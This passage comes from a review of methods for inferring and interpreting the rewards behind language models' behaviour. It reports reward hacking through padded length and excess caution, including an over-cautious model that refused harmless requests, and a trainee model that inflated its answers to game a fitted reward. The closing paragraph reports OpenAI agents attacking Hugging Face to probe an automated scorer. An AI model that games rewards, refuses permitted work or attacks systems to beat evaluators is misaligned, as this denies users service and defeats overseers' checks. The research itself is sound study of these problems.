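The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on each of five published reward models and compared the inferred rewards with the real ones. This is a more direct check than the auditor's pairs because it uses the reward's own scores. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, was between 0.81 and 0.89. The two rewards agreed on 84% to 88% of comparisons between answers. The correlation of 0.89 given in the paper's abstract is the best of the five results.

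They also trained new models on the inferred rewards. GPT-4 preferred the new model's answers to the original's in 46% to 49% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no overall preference. But direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the original's answers over the baseline's without building a separate reward, did slightly better (49.6% against 48.1%). Training can therefore reproduce the behaviour this closely without explicitly reconstructing the reward.

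An explicit reward lets researchers break it into parts. Beigi and colleagues do this with a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses another network's internal activity as a few active features from a large dictionary. They then write the reward as a sum of contributions from these features. Given roughly 100 to 500 examples of hacked answers, the method flags features that raise the reward on those examples by unusually large amounts.

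In a model biased towards long answers, it flagged 22 features, covering padding, restatement, needless caveats and wordy elaboration. In an over-cautious model, it flagged 19, mostly stock refusals and hedging. The table gives the AUROC of three measures for separating hacked answers from others.

| Kind of hacking | Training reward | Simple rule for that kind | Flagged features |
|---|---|---|---|
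| Artificial over-optimisation | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Excess length | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Excess caution | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

The flagged features did best each time, but only they benefited from the labelled examples. A comparison with a classifier trained directly on the same examples would be fairer and would show how much the inferred reward contributes. Because the method relies on these examples, it could also miss forms of hacking that nobody has anticipated. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that an analyst must already know roughly what the hacking looks like.

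Their best evidence that the flagged features matter comes from retraining the over-cautious model with a penalty on them. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful ones rose slightly, from 89.8% to 91.2%. This result would be unlikely if the features were only correlated with the excess caution.

### Eight readable features

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026) introduces PARED, a method that learns a reward designed to be readable. PARED describes each answer by eight numbers, which cover its helpfulness, harmlessness, topics and length. Another language model scores helpfulness and harmlessness. A simple classifier learns to distinguish demonstrations from the trainee model's own answers, and the reward is the logarithm of the classifier's probability that an answer is a demonstration. The reward uses the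 eight numbers, their squares and their pairwise products, so it has 44 coefficients besides a constant, few enough for a person to read.

Despite the paper's title, the demonstrations in the main experiment came from OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which answered the same kinds of prompts for adults and for children. GPT-5.1's training reward isn't public, so the experiment can't compare the inferred reward with it and instead tests whether the inferred reward is useful.

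The trainee was the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B, and a judge model compared each trained version with the original. After imitating 4,000 demonstrations, the trainee won 79.0% of comparisons, excluding ties. Further training with PARED raised this to 85.8%. Training instead on the plain average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores lowered it to 73.8%, so the weighting that PARED learned from the demonstrations made a difference. Wiliński and colleagues caution that they used a single judge model, which may favour certain styles or lengths.

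When the researchers fitted the reward once and trained the model on it without refitting, the average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, while the demonstrations averaged 532. The classifier came to rate the model's answers as more like demonstrations than the real demonstrations were, but the win rate was only 58.1%. The reward's readable coefficients helped to explain this failure. Those on length and its square were all positive, which suggested that the model had raised its reward by writing longer answers. Refitting the reward during training kept the average length near 648 tokens and produced the 85.8% win rate.

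Because of refitting, PARED also gives no single estimate of what GPT-5.1 values. If the trainee ever matched the demonstrations exactly, the best classifier would give every answer a probability of one half and the reward would be constant, so successful training would lead back to the zero-cost solution. The reward describes how the demonstrations differ from the trainee at a given moment. That makes it a good training signal, but a poor record of the demonstrator's objective.

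### From short answers to long tasks

These experiments can't rule out goal misgeneralisation. A model trained against toxicity might learn to avoid hostility, or only to avoid certain rude words. An inferred reward could fit either goal until someone tested politely worded abuse.

Long tasks create a further difficulty. The Alignment Auditor treats each output as one action, so it needs no account of how an early choice affects later ones. An agent that browses websites or runs code makes many choices, and its tools and users respond in ways it can't fully predict. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, work out what the comparison of two models reveals in that setting. For an action a in state s, and with the baseline as the reference model,

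α log(trained(a | s)/baseline(a | s)) = R(s, a) + E[V(s′)] − V(s),

where V is the value of a state under the best policy for the penalised objective, and E averages over the possible next states s′. The right-hand side is the advantage, which measures how good the action is relative to what the agent could expect in that state. It is also the reward after potential shaping, with V as the potential.

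When a model only adds tokens to its own text, each token it chooses determines the next state. The values then cancel along the text, and the sum gives the total reward up to a constant that depends on the prompt. The values don't cancel when the model uses tools with unpredictable results. Suppose an agent orders a ticket and the booking site fails at random half the time, which ends the task. Only the successful run earns a reward, but the comparison gives both runs the same score because the agent made the same choices in each. That score is useful for judging decisions apart from luck, but it doesn't recover the reward.

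Oh and colleagues used the score to choose the best of eight attempts, predict failures and locate mistakes. It did better than reward models trained for the purpose. They measured success at the tasks but did not compare the score with a known training reward.

Other work on agents and reasoning also uses inferred rewards mainly to improve performance. *rePIRL* (2026) learns rewards for the steps of a reasoning model from expert solutions, treating every token as an action. *A Context Engineering Framework for Improving Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) learns a reward from ranked runs of mixed quality, and a language model can do the ranking. It avoids assuming that the successful runs were optimal. Neither these experiments nor the arithmetic test by Kim and colleagues trained an agent on a known reward over many steps and then tried to recover that reward from its behaviour.

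METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) used different evidence to examine a real incident in which OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It analysed about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files, and concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how an automated scorer worked. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. A method that fitted rewards to their actions and assumed their beliefs were correct could have wrongly concluded that they valued hiding their cheating for its own sake.
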